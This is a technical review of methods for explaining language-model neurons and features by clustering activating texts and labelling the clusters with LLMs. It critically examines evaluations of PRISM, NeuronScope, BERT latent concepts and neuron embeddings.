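If each annotator calls 90% of labels acceptable, two of them would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 means they actually agree about 95% of the time. For accuracy, if each calls 75% of labels accurate, chance agreement is 62.5%, and a kappa of 0.34 means they actually agree only about 75% of the time. (The study's text gives this kappa as 0.31, which makes little difference.) Annotators agreed much more on whether a label was wrong than on whether it was precise, and a label needs to be precise to predict where a feature fires.

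The comparison with human labels somewhat favours ChatGPT, because the human labels were codes for a place in a taxonomy, such as semantic, then entertainment, then sport, then ice hockey, while ChatGPT wrote ordinary phrases. More worryingly, they named different kinds of property. People gave 16.7% of the clusters a lexical label, for a shared property of the words' form such as a hyphen or a capital letter. ChatGPT gave 1.1% a lexical label and 85.5% a label about meaning.

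### Evidence from newer models

Later tests confirm that language models write useful labels, though the results depend on what forms the clusters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models were unreliable when they had to form the clusters themselves. When an algorithm supplied the clusters, the models' descriptions could score higher than the published human ones on how well they matched the papers, the clusters and the links between papers. These scores are automatic, so they don't show that a specialist would prefer the models' descriptions.

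*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) had models group and describe errors in generated text. Another language model compared GPT-4o's descriptions with annotators' descriptions and scored them 0.62 to 0.70 on synthetic data, but 0.33 to 0.42 on real data. GPT-4o's groups also hardly matched the annotators' groups on the real data, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.15, so poor naming only partly explains the low scores there.

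Two studies tested whether a model could match labels to texts. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, a judge model was given the labels of all 64 clusters and placed new texts in the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Miller and colleagues asked a model which of five passages fitted a label, and it was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They used a small Llama model both to write the labels and to judge them, and did not let it reason first. The labels in both studies are informative, but many texts were matched incorrectly, and it isn't clear how many of those errors come from the judge.

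Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and would probably do better on the same tests. But even a better labeller can't name a property that isn't evident from its prompt.

### Typical errors on the "back" clusters

A label can be too broad. A cluster containing "money back" and "cash back" might be labelled "money", which also covers bank accounts and salaries. Mousi and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave the label "numerical data" to clusters of cricket scores, percentages and prices. Adding ten sentences of context improved about a quarter of the poor labels (11 of 40, or 9 of 38 according to their appendix). *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) offers a way to detect overly broad labels, in which a second model has to recover the cluster's members from the name alone. Given "money", it would also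 pick out many texts from other clusters.

Other labels fit only a cluster's most striking members. K-means put "full back" in the same cluster as "back in 1990" and "back in March", and a labeller would probably still have called the cluster "past dates". ChatGPT made this mistake with a cluster of Irish names, which it described as surnames with the prefix "Mc" although many lacked it.

The remedy is to check the label against individual texts. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to assign themes to posts one by one. Annotators judged 500 random posts from X and 500 from Bluesky. On Bluesky, they found the assigned theme adequate about 90% of the time, more often than themes assigned by embedding similarity. A check like this should show that "past dates" doesn't fit "full back", and the researcher can then report that the label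 covers two of the three fragments.

All three original labels, "refunds", "the body" and "past dates", are wrong in a subtler way, because they name a topic when the shared property is a word. The same happens with grammatical forms. For example, ChatGPT labelled a cluster of third-person singular present-tense verbs as actions and events in news articles.

Mousi and colleagues asked for the sequence of letters or words that the items had in common, or "NA" if there was none. This prompt corrected every wrong label in the clusters with a shared lexical form, but they wrote it after seeing those errors, so it may do less well on new clusters. A similar prompt for parts of speech also helped. The first prompt should return "back" for all three "back" clusters.

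*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses a single prompt that asks for semantic, structural, lexical and topical relations. Models can identify shared spelling when the instructions allow for it. For example, GPT-4o-mini labeled one of Shin and Kim's units "Rosetta & Rose Entities", and the unit's top sentences mention a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont.

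A shared word isn't proof either, so it is best to keep both labels and compare them on new text.

The last error is a fluent label for a group whose members have nothing in common. Given one fragment from each "back" cluster, such as "cash back", "sore back" and "back in 1990", a language model could easily label them "compensation for an old injury". Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT named 21 of the 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable, and they count this as a success. Some of these labels look right, such as one for motorsport terms. But the researchers didn't test ChatGPT on random groups, so we can't tell how many of the 21 it would have named even if their members had nothing in common.

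*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* flags a cluster as incoherent when its representative texts don't support the summary, which would catch the old injury example. A more general check is to mix random groups in with the real clusters and count how many of each the labeller names. PRISM's evaluation does a version of this. The random groups have to come from the wider corpus, because the invented feature's own fragments all share the word "back".

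## Complete systems and what they measured

PRISM carries out every step of the method automatically, from choosing the texts to scoring the labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests it on 239 features from four models. PRISM's best scores on neurons are much higher than those of earlier methods, but PRISM had five attempts per feature in this comparison, while every other method had one.

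### From web pages to five labels

PRISM runs the explained model over C4, a large collection of web pages, in excerpts cut or padded to 512 tokens. It averages a feature's activation over each excerpt and takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages. If the corpus had a million excerpts, the top percentile would contain 10,000, and PRISM would take about one in ten. Taking the 1,000 highest instead would cover only the top 0.1%.

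A single activation of 10 averages to only 0.02 over 512 tokens, so the selection favours texts in which the feature is steadily active. This suits neurons better than SAE features.

The sentence encoder gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct then embeds each excerpt, and k-means divides the vectors into five clusters. The encoder receives the whole excerpt, with no indication of where the feature fired, so the clusters will mostly reflect what the web pages are about, as in the Lisbon example.

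Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model since withdrawn, labels each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it with the highest average activation, so it receives at most 100 of the 1,000 excerpts. The broad sample affects the clustering, but the labels still come from each cluster's most strongly activating excerpts. Square brackets mark the tokens whose activation is positive and in the top 10% for that excerpt, up to 51 tokens.

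Gemini is prompted to concentrate on the bracketed tokens and ignore words that come after them. It must give overarching concepts and may not list the highlighted words or quote the texts. The ban on listing highlighted words rules out the right answer for the invented "back" feature. Gemini would see "back" in brackets in every excerpt but would still have to write something like "refunds".

Labelling takes about nine minutes per feature on one GPU, and testing takes another three. Labelling the 3.9 million SAE features that Cho and colleagues used would therefore take one GPU about 67 years, although one pass over the corpus could process many features at once.

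### The scores

To test a label, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. Kopf and colleagues compare the feature's average activation on these texts with its average activation on 1,000 random control texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. Each AUC therefore comes from 10,000 pairs of one new text and one control text. The table gives the mean AUC over about 60 features per model, with 95% confidence intervals:

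| Method | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | GPT-2 Small, SAE features | Gemma Scope, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) |
| PRISM, average label | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | – | – | – |
| Transluce-Explain | – | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | – | – |
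| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.62 (0.53–0.72) |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |
| MaxAct | unclear | 0.54 (0.46–0.63) | 0.53 (0.49–0.58) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) |

GPT-Explain is the method of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, and Transluce-Explain is a similar one from the research organisation Transluce. Output-Centric is the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. MaxAct is the simplest method, in which a language model reads the five most activating excerpts out of 10,000, using PRISM's prompt. Its published score for GPT-2 XL is probably a copying mistake, because the score and the accompanying percentage, 11.86%, are both identical to those for GPT-2 Small. That percentage is 7 of 59 features, and no whole number of the 60 neurons tested in GPT-2 XL would give it.

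PRISM's best label does well on both sets of neurons. On GPT-2 Small it only ties with Output-Centric, and on Gemma Scope it scores below all three single-label methods, though the intervals overlap. The average label matches GPT-Explain on GPT-2 XL, and on the other three sets of features it scores below every single-label method. Someone who receives five labels without their scores can't tell which is best, so the average is the fairer measure of their quality.

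### How much comes from picking the best

To help distinguish good labels from those that score well by chance, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that PRISM had written for other neurons, then tested these as before. The average score fell to 0.52 (0.48–0.57), close to chance. But the best of the five labels still reached 0.65 (0.56–0.74), slightly above the 0.64 that GPT-Explain scored with a single label written for the right neuron.

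This is what taking a maximum does. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If a label has nothing to do with a feature, so that the $m$ new texts and $n$ control texts activate it equally, the AUC still varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 10 new texts and 1,000 controls, the standard deviation of a useless label's score is 0.092. The best of five useless labels should therefore score about 0.5 + 1.16 × 0.092, or 0.61. The observed 0.65 is a little higher, perhaps because some borrowed labels happen to partly fit the new neuron, or because the ten texts Gemini writes for one label are too similar to be independent.

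PRISM's best label scores 0.20 higher than its random counterpart, and its average label scores 0.13 higher. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, so the labels contain real information about GPT-2 XL's neurons. However, the chance level for the best label is about 0.65 rather than 0.5, so its score of 0.85 is less impressive than it seems.

It is less clear that the clustering contributes much. Kopf and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of clusters. The last column below estimates how much the scores of one neuron's labels vary. It is the gap between the best and average label scores, divided by the gap expected for draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten).

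| Labels per neuron | Best | Average | Gap | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 5 random labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With one cluster, Gemini labels the 20 strongest excerpts without any clustering. This single label scores 0.75 (0.66–0.83), well above the average label with five clusters. So about half of the improvement from GPT-Explain's 0.64 to PRISM's 0.85 must come from something other than clustering, such as the excerpts, the prompt or the labelling model.

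The rest could come from clustering or from having more attempts. Kopf and colleagues think that more clusters isolate finer patterns and so improve the best label. That may be true, but the estimated standard deviation hardly changes between three and ten labels, and extra attempts with the same variation would raise the best score in much the same way. If a neuron had five distinct meanings and each cluster captured one, all five labels should beat the control texts and the average should stay high, but the average falls steadily as labels are added.

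Another of their checks replaced the high-activation excerpts with random web text and assigned it to clusters at random. The best label then scored 0.68 and the average 0.54. This changes both the selection and the clustering, so the scores don't show which one matters. A more useful test would keep the 1,000 strong excerpts, shuffle them among the five clusters and label those. If the best shuffled label also scored about 0.85, the clustering would be adding nothing.

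To report a best label fairly, a researcher can pick it using one set of generated texts and score it on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't inflate the score. Alternatively, the researcher can give every method five attempts.

### The model that writes the test texts

The choice of labelling model made little difference on GPT-2 XL. With labels from Qwen3 32B, a model with openly available weights, the best and average scores were the same as with Gemini, and with DeepSeek R1 they were 0.79 and 0.61. Changing the model that writes the test texts had a much larger effect:

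| Writer of the test texts | PRISM, best | PRISM, average | GPT-Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues describe these scores as slightly lower and stress that PRISM stays ahead. But the best score for the same labels drops from 0.85 to 0.58 when Qwen3 writes the texts. Sampling noise alone would be expected to give the best of five useless labels a higher score, 0.61. PRISM also stays ahead only when it is judged by its best label. With each of the three other writers, its average label scores slightly below GPT-Explain.

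GPT-Explain's labels come from GPT-4, and their score also falls, from 0.64 to 0.54, so the drops can't all be due to Gemini understanding its own labels better than other models do. The texts themselves must differ in some way, perhaps in length or style. Until someone identifies the difference, an AUC of this kind describes a label together with a particular writer, and researchers should test with at least two writers before trusting it.

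### Scores below chance on SAE features

An AUC of 0.43 for the average Gemma Scope label means that texts written to match the label activate the feature less often than random text does. This can happen even if the label doesn't describe the opposite of the concept. Suppose a feature stays at zero on all ten texts written to match its label and fires somewhere in 20% of the control texts. The matching texts then score lower than those control texts and tie with the rest. If each tie counts as half a win, the AUC is 0.40.

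(The formula in the paper gives no credit for ties. Under that rule, though, silent features would score zero, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.51 on GPT-2 Small, where only 13% of labels raised the mean activation above that of the control texts. The code therefore probably counts ties as half.)

Text length may contribute. The prompt to Gemini specifies ten "sentences" of 512 words each, and language models seldom write sentences that long. If the new texts were much shorter than the control texts, a feature that fires on a rare token would have had fewer chances to do so.

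Kopf and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that neurons can be described more reliably than SAE features. The scores could instead result from PRISM's method, which selects excerpts by average activation and then tests with the same average. This suits features that fire on many tokens. On Gemma Scope, MaxAct and the Neuronpedia labels did better on the same test, so PRISM causes at least part of the problem.

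Padding could also affect the scores. One of PRISM's labels for a Llama neuron is "End-of-sequence tokens following descriptions of services, products, or academic programs", with an AUC of 0.99. End-of-sequence tokens mark the end of a text, and many programs also use them as padding. If PRISM's code did, this neuron may respond to the padding, and any short test text would activate it regardless of subject. A check with random labels would reveal this, because they would score just as well, but the published check covers only GPT-2 XL.

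### Three labels that may share a spelling

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* lists labels for four features to show that PRISM can find several meaningful patterns in one feature. Three of the labels for an SAE feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small are:

| Label | AUC |
|---|---|
| Financial institutions, people's names, and technical terminology related to medical scans | 0.58 |
| A person's name containing "ib" | 0.89 |
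| International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis | 0.99 |

The simplest explanation for these labels is that the feature fires on a word piece spelled "ib", in capitals or not, and that the encoder separated the excerpts by subject, as it did in the invented "back" example. "IBM" begins with "IB", "fibrosis" contains "ib", and the second label mentions these letters. The feature looks polysemantic because a computer company and a lung disease have nothing obvious in common.

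The scores can't show whether the feature responds to spelling or subject, because a text about IBM and cystic fibrosis will contain the letters "ib" as well as both subjects. Testing the feature on new text could. If it responds to spelling, "Ibiza" and "ibuprofen" should activate it, while a text about Microsoft and asthma should not.

The same paper's main example is a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gives it three labels: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. The labels score between 0.98 and 0.99, which is unlikely to be luck, but the three sets of test texts overlap, because a text about a personal experience will normally contain the word "a" and often a number. The scores therefore show that each kind of text activates the neuron, but not that the neuron has three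 separate meanings.

### A score for polysemanticity

PRISM also estimates how polysemantic a feature is. It embeds the five labels with the same encoder that embedded the excerpts, calculates the cosine similarity of each of the ten pairs, and takes the average. PRISM calls this average the "polysemanticity score", although a lower value means that the feature is more polysemantic.

The score measures how different the labels are, which depends on the clustering as well as the feature. K-means always divides the excerpts into five clusters with different embeddings, so the labels will always vary somewhat. For the invented feature, the labels "refunds", "the body" and "past dates" would produce a low score, although the feature responds to one word.

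Poor labels can also lower the score. For Llama's neurons, the score was often close to that of labels drawn at random from other features. Kopf and colleagues infer that the labels of Llama's features are more diverse than those of other models. But Llama's average label has an AUC of 0.52, so most of these labels barely predict when the neuron fires, and five labels that are wrong in different ways will also differ from one another. Gemma Scope's labels were the most alike of any model's and predicted worst, so agreement among labels is not evidence that they are correct.

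A small study compared PRISM's score with human judgement. Seven students who had no part in the project read excerpts for eight features, in five clusters of 20 per feature, and labelled each cluster. They then rated how similar their own labels were. For a GPT-2 XL neuron with varied labels, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. Two Gemma Scope features with high scores got average human ratings of 0.90 and 0.80.

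The participants spent an average of 140 minutes, or about three and a half minutes per cluster, including the ratings. They started from clusters that PRISM had already formed, so their agreement with PRISM suggests that Gemini summarises a cluster much as a person would, but doesn't show whether the clusters match anything the feature responds to. People given the three "back" clusters would probably rate them as unrelated, too.

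### NeuronScope: clustering statements about a neuron

*NeuronScope* clusters parts of a written description of the neuron instead of the excerpts themselves. It has five steps:

1. Collect the texts that activate the neuron most, from web pages and from conversations with chatbots.
2. Have GPT-4o write draft explanations that keep every plausible cue, even if the result is long and mixed.
3. Have GPT-4o split the drafts into single conditions, each a complete sentence that begins "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when".
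4. Embed the conditions and cluster them with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of two. The condition nearest the centre of each cluster represents it.
5. Improve each representative over up to five rounds. In every round, GPT-4o sees the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best.

In the last step, a simulator (a fine-tuned Llama model) uses an explanation to predict the neuron's activation on held-out text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no linear relation.

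This order of steps would help with the "back" feature. GPT-4o receives the excerpts together, with the active tokens marked, and can write that the neuron activates on the word "back". That sentence then becomes an item for clustering. The sentence encoder only has to recognise that "activates on the word 'back'" and "activates when 'back' appears" mean the same, which encoders do well. However, the clusters can contain only hypotheses that GPT-4o wrote, and the number of clusters depends partly on how many hypotheses the drafts include. HDBSCAN can also discard a correct hypothesis as noise if it appears only once.

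The experiments cover 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. These were the neurons that were active most often, so the results may not hold for rarer ones. The ranges below are across layers:

| Model | Score before refinement | Score after refinement | Explanations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
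| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Refinement raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. This is the paper's only numerical comparison, and both versions split and cluster the drafts in the same way, so it is evidence that refinement helps, but not that clustering does. Testing clustering would require a comparison with one unsplit explanation refined for just as long.

For each explanation, the system makes up to 40 attempts, in five rounds of eight candidates, and keeps the one that scores highest with the simulator. Some of the gain is luck unless the final score comes from texts that weren't used to choose the explanation. Some may also come from wording that suits this particular simulator without describing the neuron any better.

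The paper's examples are a reason to be cautious about the number of explanations. For one Llama neuron, the three explanations are that it fires on the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), on towns known for an institution or event, and on the names of any populated places worldwide. Each includes the one before, so they are versions of one idea that differ in breadth. An older method's description of the same neuron mentions American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. Testing whether "Paris" activates the neuron would be easy and would eliminate at least one of these accounts.

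Another neuron's final explanations include one about code with unusual or missing content between double curly braces. In other examples from the paper, double curly braces mark the active tokens for GPT-4o, as in "{{Select}}-Object". GPT-4o probably mistook the highlighting for part of the text, and refinement then rewrote the mistake as a fluent sentence. PRISM's prompt guards against this by forbidding any mention of its brackets. The same neuron's drafts also mention words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of its six final explanations do.

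### Phrases behind a classifier's decisions

The system in *Caption Bottleneck Models* classifies images in two stages. First, a vision-language model writes several captions for each image, usually five, and a program replaces any class names in them with neutral words. Then a text classifier built on RoBERTa scores each class using only the captions, and the system averages the scores across an image's captions to predict its class.

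To find the concepts for a class, the system takes only training images that the classifier got right. Attribution then proposes phrases. For each token $t$ with starting vector $e_t$, the system calculates

$$s_t=\left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t}\odot e_t\right\rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the score of the correct class. In words, it multiplies each entry of the token's vector by how strongly the class score reacts to that entry, and adds up the sizes of the results. The candidates are runs of neighbouring words with a high total. Since no token's value can be negative, a longer run never scores lower than a shorter one inside it, so the proposals lean towards long phrases. The values also ignore direction, so a word that counts against the class can be proposed as well.

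Masking corrects some of this. The system removes each candidate phrase and records how far the class score falls, counting a rise as zero. Suppose the caption "a small bird with a red crown and black wings" gives a class a score of 6.0. Removing "red crown" lowers the score to 4.2, so that phrase gets 1.8. Removing "black wings" lowers it to 5.9, so that phrase gets 0.1. Removing "small" raises it to 6.2, so that word gets 0.

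Removing one phrase at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If the caption mentioned both a "red crown" and a "crimson head", removing either one alone might leave the classifier just as confident, so both would score close to zero. Carter and colleagues' search handles this case better because each phrase could form its own sufficient subset.

HDBSCAN then clusters the phrases within each class, and the system merges nearly identical clusters and names each cluster after the phrase closest to its centre. Taking the vectors from the classifier's own encoder removes one source of false labels, but training also pushed that encoder towards giving similar vectors to everything that indicates the same class. It could place "red crown" near "black wings" because both indicate the same species of bird. The classifier also learned from full captions, so its vectors for two-word phrases may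 be less reliable.

Each cluster's importance is the sum of its phrases' masking scores. This favors clusters with many phrases, so 200 phrases that each lower the class score by 0.1 outrank ten that each lower it by 1.5. Reporting the average as well would show whether a concept has a strong effect or is merely common.

Several of the paper's measurements concern the quality of the phrases. In one of them, on a dataset of 200 bird species, GPT-3.5 judged 92% of the phrases to be associated with the right species, compared with 86% and 46% for two methods that start from lists of concepts written by a language model. This shows that the phrases suit the birds, but a phrase can be true of a species and still play no part in the classifier's decisions.

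A test with added text comes closer to the decisions. For the 20 classes in each dataset that the classifier most often got wrong, the system added the top concept of the correct class to every caption and ran the same classifier again:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

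The added phrases clearly influence the classifier. But the evaluation includes no comparison with other phrases from the same class, such as a low-ranked concept or a random piece of a caption, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on the ranking.

The test also covers only the phrase that names each cluster, which leaves the same gap as "papaya" did for the beer reviews. To test the cluster as a concept, the researcher would have to add wordings that never appeared in it, such as "scarlet cap" for "red crown".

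## Clustering in the explained model's own activations

PRISM groups excerpts that a sentence encoder places close together. The encoder learned to do this from pairs of similar texts, while the explained model learned to predict the next token, so the two may group the same excerpts differently. A label can then be true of every excerpt in a cluster and still miss why the feature fired. The alternative is to cluster the vectors that the explained model itself computes for the excerpts.

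Language models differ in how they group text. Specht and colleagues clustered the token vectors of nine models and measured how much pairs of models agreed on which tokens belong together. Qwen models of different sizes agreed strongly, but models from different families agreed only weakly, so no single encoder can match them all. The comparison is limited because many tokens didn't fall into any cluster. The median share that did was 45%, and the share dropped from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones.

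Clustering the model's own whole vectors could still split the invented "back" feature into refunds, body parts and dates. To predict what follows "money back", a model has to represent the refund as well as the word, so its vector at "back" probably contains both.

### Latent concepts in BERT

Much of the early work on clustering a model's own vectors comes from a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran BERT on 250,000 news sentences and kept the vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences. At each layer, they divided these vectors into 1,000 clusters with Ward's criterion. They call a cluster a latent concept if people can find a meaning in it. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. The labels ChatGPT produced in 2023 were for clusters of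 this kind.

Some clusters are fine-grained. One contains decimal numbers used as percentages, and its closest neighbour in the tree contains decimal numbers used for sums of money. Another groups "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid" and "Nanny", and it includes "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that doesn't mention anyone's sex. This association is in BERT itself, and an explanation based on a different encoder might leave it out.

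The 87.1% figure is hard to interpret. The annotators could accept any shared property, from a topic to a capital letter, and they judged only real clusters, so we don't know how often they would have found a meaning in a random group of words.

Because annotation is slow, the group also matched clusters to linguistic categories automatically. If $C$ is a cluster and $T$ is the set of words with a given tag, such as "plural noun", the cluster is aligned with the tag when

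$$\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|}\ge\theta$$

With $\theta$ at 0.9, a cluster of 100 words needs at least 90 plural nouns to count as a plural-noun cluster. In BERT's final layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other type of category matched more than 10% of the clusters. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose from 30% to 50%.

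*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to seven models. The printed formula divides by the number of words with the tag instead of the size of the cluster. This is probably an error, because a single cluster would then have to contain 90% of all plural nouns to match that category. Depending on the model, between 43.6% and 72.4% of clusters matched at least one category. XLM-R, a multilingual model, had the highest figure, but it hasn't necessarily learned the most grammar. It cuts words into small pieces, and many of its clusters simply share a string of letters.

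The results also depend on the layer. In early layers, the clusters mostly reflect shared letters, suffixes or dictionary meanings, while clusters match grammatical categories most often around layers 8 to 10 of 12. The six "back" fragments would therefore probably form one cluster in the earliest layers, where every "back" has almost the same vector, and might separate in later ones. A feature's position in the model determines which layer to use to explain it, but a classifier's decision depends on all the layers, so the researcher has to choose one.

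Hawasly and colleagues later switched from Ward's method to k-means so that they could cluster all 906,000 of their word vectors instead of about a quarter. The larger sample raised the share of k-means clusters that matched a part of speech from 60.2% to 68.3%. It also raised coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matches, from 60.0% to 75.5%. Without the coverage measure, a clustering that found only nouns could score well.

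These percentages are not comparable with the 30% for the original BERT, because Hawasly and colleagues first trained their copy of BERT to tag parts of speech, which pushes the vectors in its last layers towards those categories. This training is useful for comparing algorithms because it provides a known answer to recover, but the results reveal little about which concepts a language model forms without it. Alignment is also measured only against categories that linguists already had, so a cluster that captures something new counts as a failure.

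### Explaining a single prediction

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* uses these clusters to explain individual classifier decisions. The researchers first cluster word vectors from the training data into 400 or 600 groups. For a new text, they use integrated gradients to find the tokens that account for half of the total attribution. A small classifier then assigns each of those tokens to a cluster based on its vector, and the other members of the cluster serve as the explanation. For example, the cluster assigned to "trump" can show whether the model represents the word as a verb or a family name.

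In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the token with the highest attribution is usually the marker at the start of the text. The cluster then consists of whole sentences instead of words, which makes it harder to interpret.

In BERT's last layer, the assignment step chose the right cluster for 84.2% of vectors in part-of-speech tagging and 68.2% in sentiment classification. Despite these errors, annotators who studied 50 predictions judged that the cluster helped them understand 44 of them. A summary written by ChatGPT helped with only 17, including one of the 22 wrong predictions.

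The researchers also tested whether the clusters affect the model's predictions. They subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster from the text's vector in the last layer of RoBERTa. This changed 44.0% of sentiment predictions and 46.4% of toxicity predictions, while random vectors of the same size changed about 0.1%. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, subtracting the cluster's vector changed only 8.8% of predictions.

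Random vectors are a weak comparison here. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters consisted almost entirely of texts from one class, positive or negative. A cluster's average vector therefore mostly represents its class, and subtracting the average of any other positive cluster might change a positive prediction just as often. The experiment shows that the classifier depends on the difference between positive and negative, but not that it depends on the particular cluster shown to the user.

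### Neuron embeddings

All these methods compare whole vectors, although a neuron responds to only part of the vector it receives. It multiplies each entry of the incoming vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, keeps the products and leaves out the addition:

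$$e=h\odot w$$

Here $w$ lists the neuron's input weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Two texts get similar vectors $e$, called neuron embeddings, if the same entries made the neuron fire on both.

Suppose the incoming vector has only three entries, one each for the word "back", money and the body. The vector is (1, 3, 0) for "money back" and (1, 0, 3) for "lower back". One neuron has the weights (2, 0.1, 0.1), so it responds mainly to the word. Another has the weights (0, 1, 1), so it responds to money and to the body.

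| Vectors compared | "money back" | "lower back" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming vectors | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 |
| Neuron embeddings, weights (2, 0.1, 0.1) | (2, 0.3, 0) | (2, 0, 0.3) | 0.98 |
| Neuron embeddings, weights (0, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |

Both neurons fire on both fragments, with sums of 2.3 for the word neuron and 3 for the other. Foote merges clusters up to a cosine distance of 0.5, which correctly gives the word neuron one cluster and the other neuron two. A sentence encoder would produce the same clusters for both neurons, because it processes only the texts. PRISM fixes the number of clusters in advance, which the distance threshold makes unnecessary.

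The example is simple because each property has its own entry. In a real model, superposition spreads a property over many entries, and the result then depends on the axes in which the model stores its vectors. If we rotated the axes so that the weights (0, 1, 1) lay along a single axis, the neuron's activations would stay the same. But each embedding would have only one non-zero entry, all texts that activate the neuron would have a cosine similarity of 1, and the neuron would appear to have a single meaning. Foote claims in the abstract that neuron embeddings remove the risk of introducing outside structure, but correctly claims in the main text only that they reduce it.

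Foote applied the method to GPT-2 small with 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 texts on which the activation reached at least 75% of its highest known value. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concern numbers of events. Another neuron had two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other. Someone who read ten of that neuron's texts at random would miss the rare behaviour about 82% of the time, so clustering a longer list is useful here.

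Compared with clustering the incoming vectors, neuron embeddings lowered the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. These results are encouraging, but tighter, better-separated clusters are not necessarily more accurate. If a few of a neuron's weights are much larger than the rest, multiplying by them produces vectors dominated by a few entries, which could improve both distances regardless of what the clusters mean. Repeating the procedure with a different neuron's weights would show how much of the improvement depends on using the neuron's own.

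The method also works for SAE features, since each feature starts from a weighted sum of the model's activations. An SAE feature that fires on the word "back" in every context should get one cluster if the entries that encode the word dominate the products of weights and activations.

### Recursive k-means on a whole layer

Researchers can also cluster all of a layer's activations without choosing a feature first, and then label the clusters instead of features. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher collected nearly 25 million token vectors from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, subtracted their mean and rescaled each to length 1. The researcher used k-means to divide a sample of a million vectors into 64 clusters, and then to split every cluster in two repeatedly until there were 2,048.

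Many of the clusters look sensible, with groups for place names, drug codes and verbs. A group of nouns divided further into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. But other splits separated nothing recognisable, and one left forms such as "is" and "was" on both sides. The word "in" got several clusters, including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. So clustering the model's own vectors can separate uses of a single word by context, as clustering with the sentence encoder did for "back".

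To measure how coherent the clusters are, the researcher used a decoy test. Gemini 2.5 Flash received two sets of 20 excerpts, with one token marked in each excerpt. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to identify the single-cluster set, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. Over 500 trials, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from the features of an SAE trained on the same layer.

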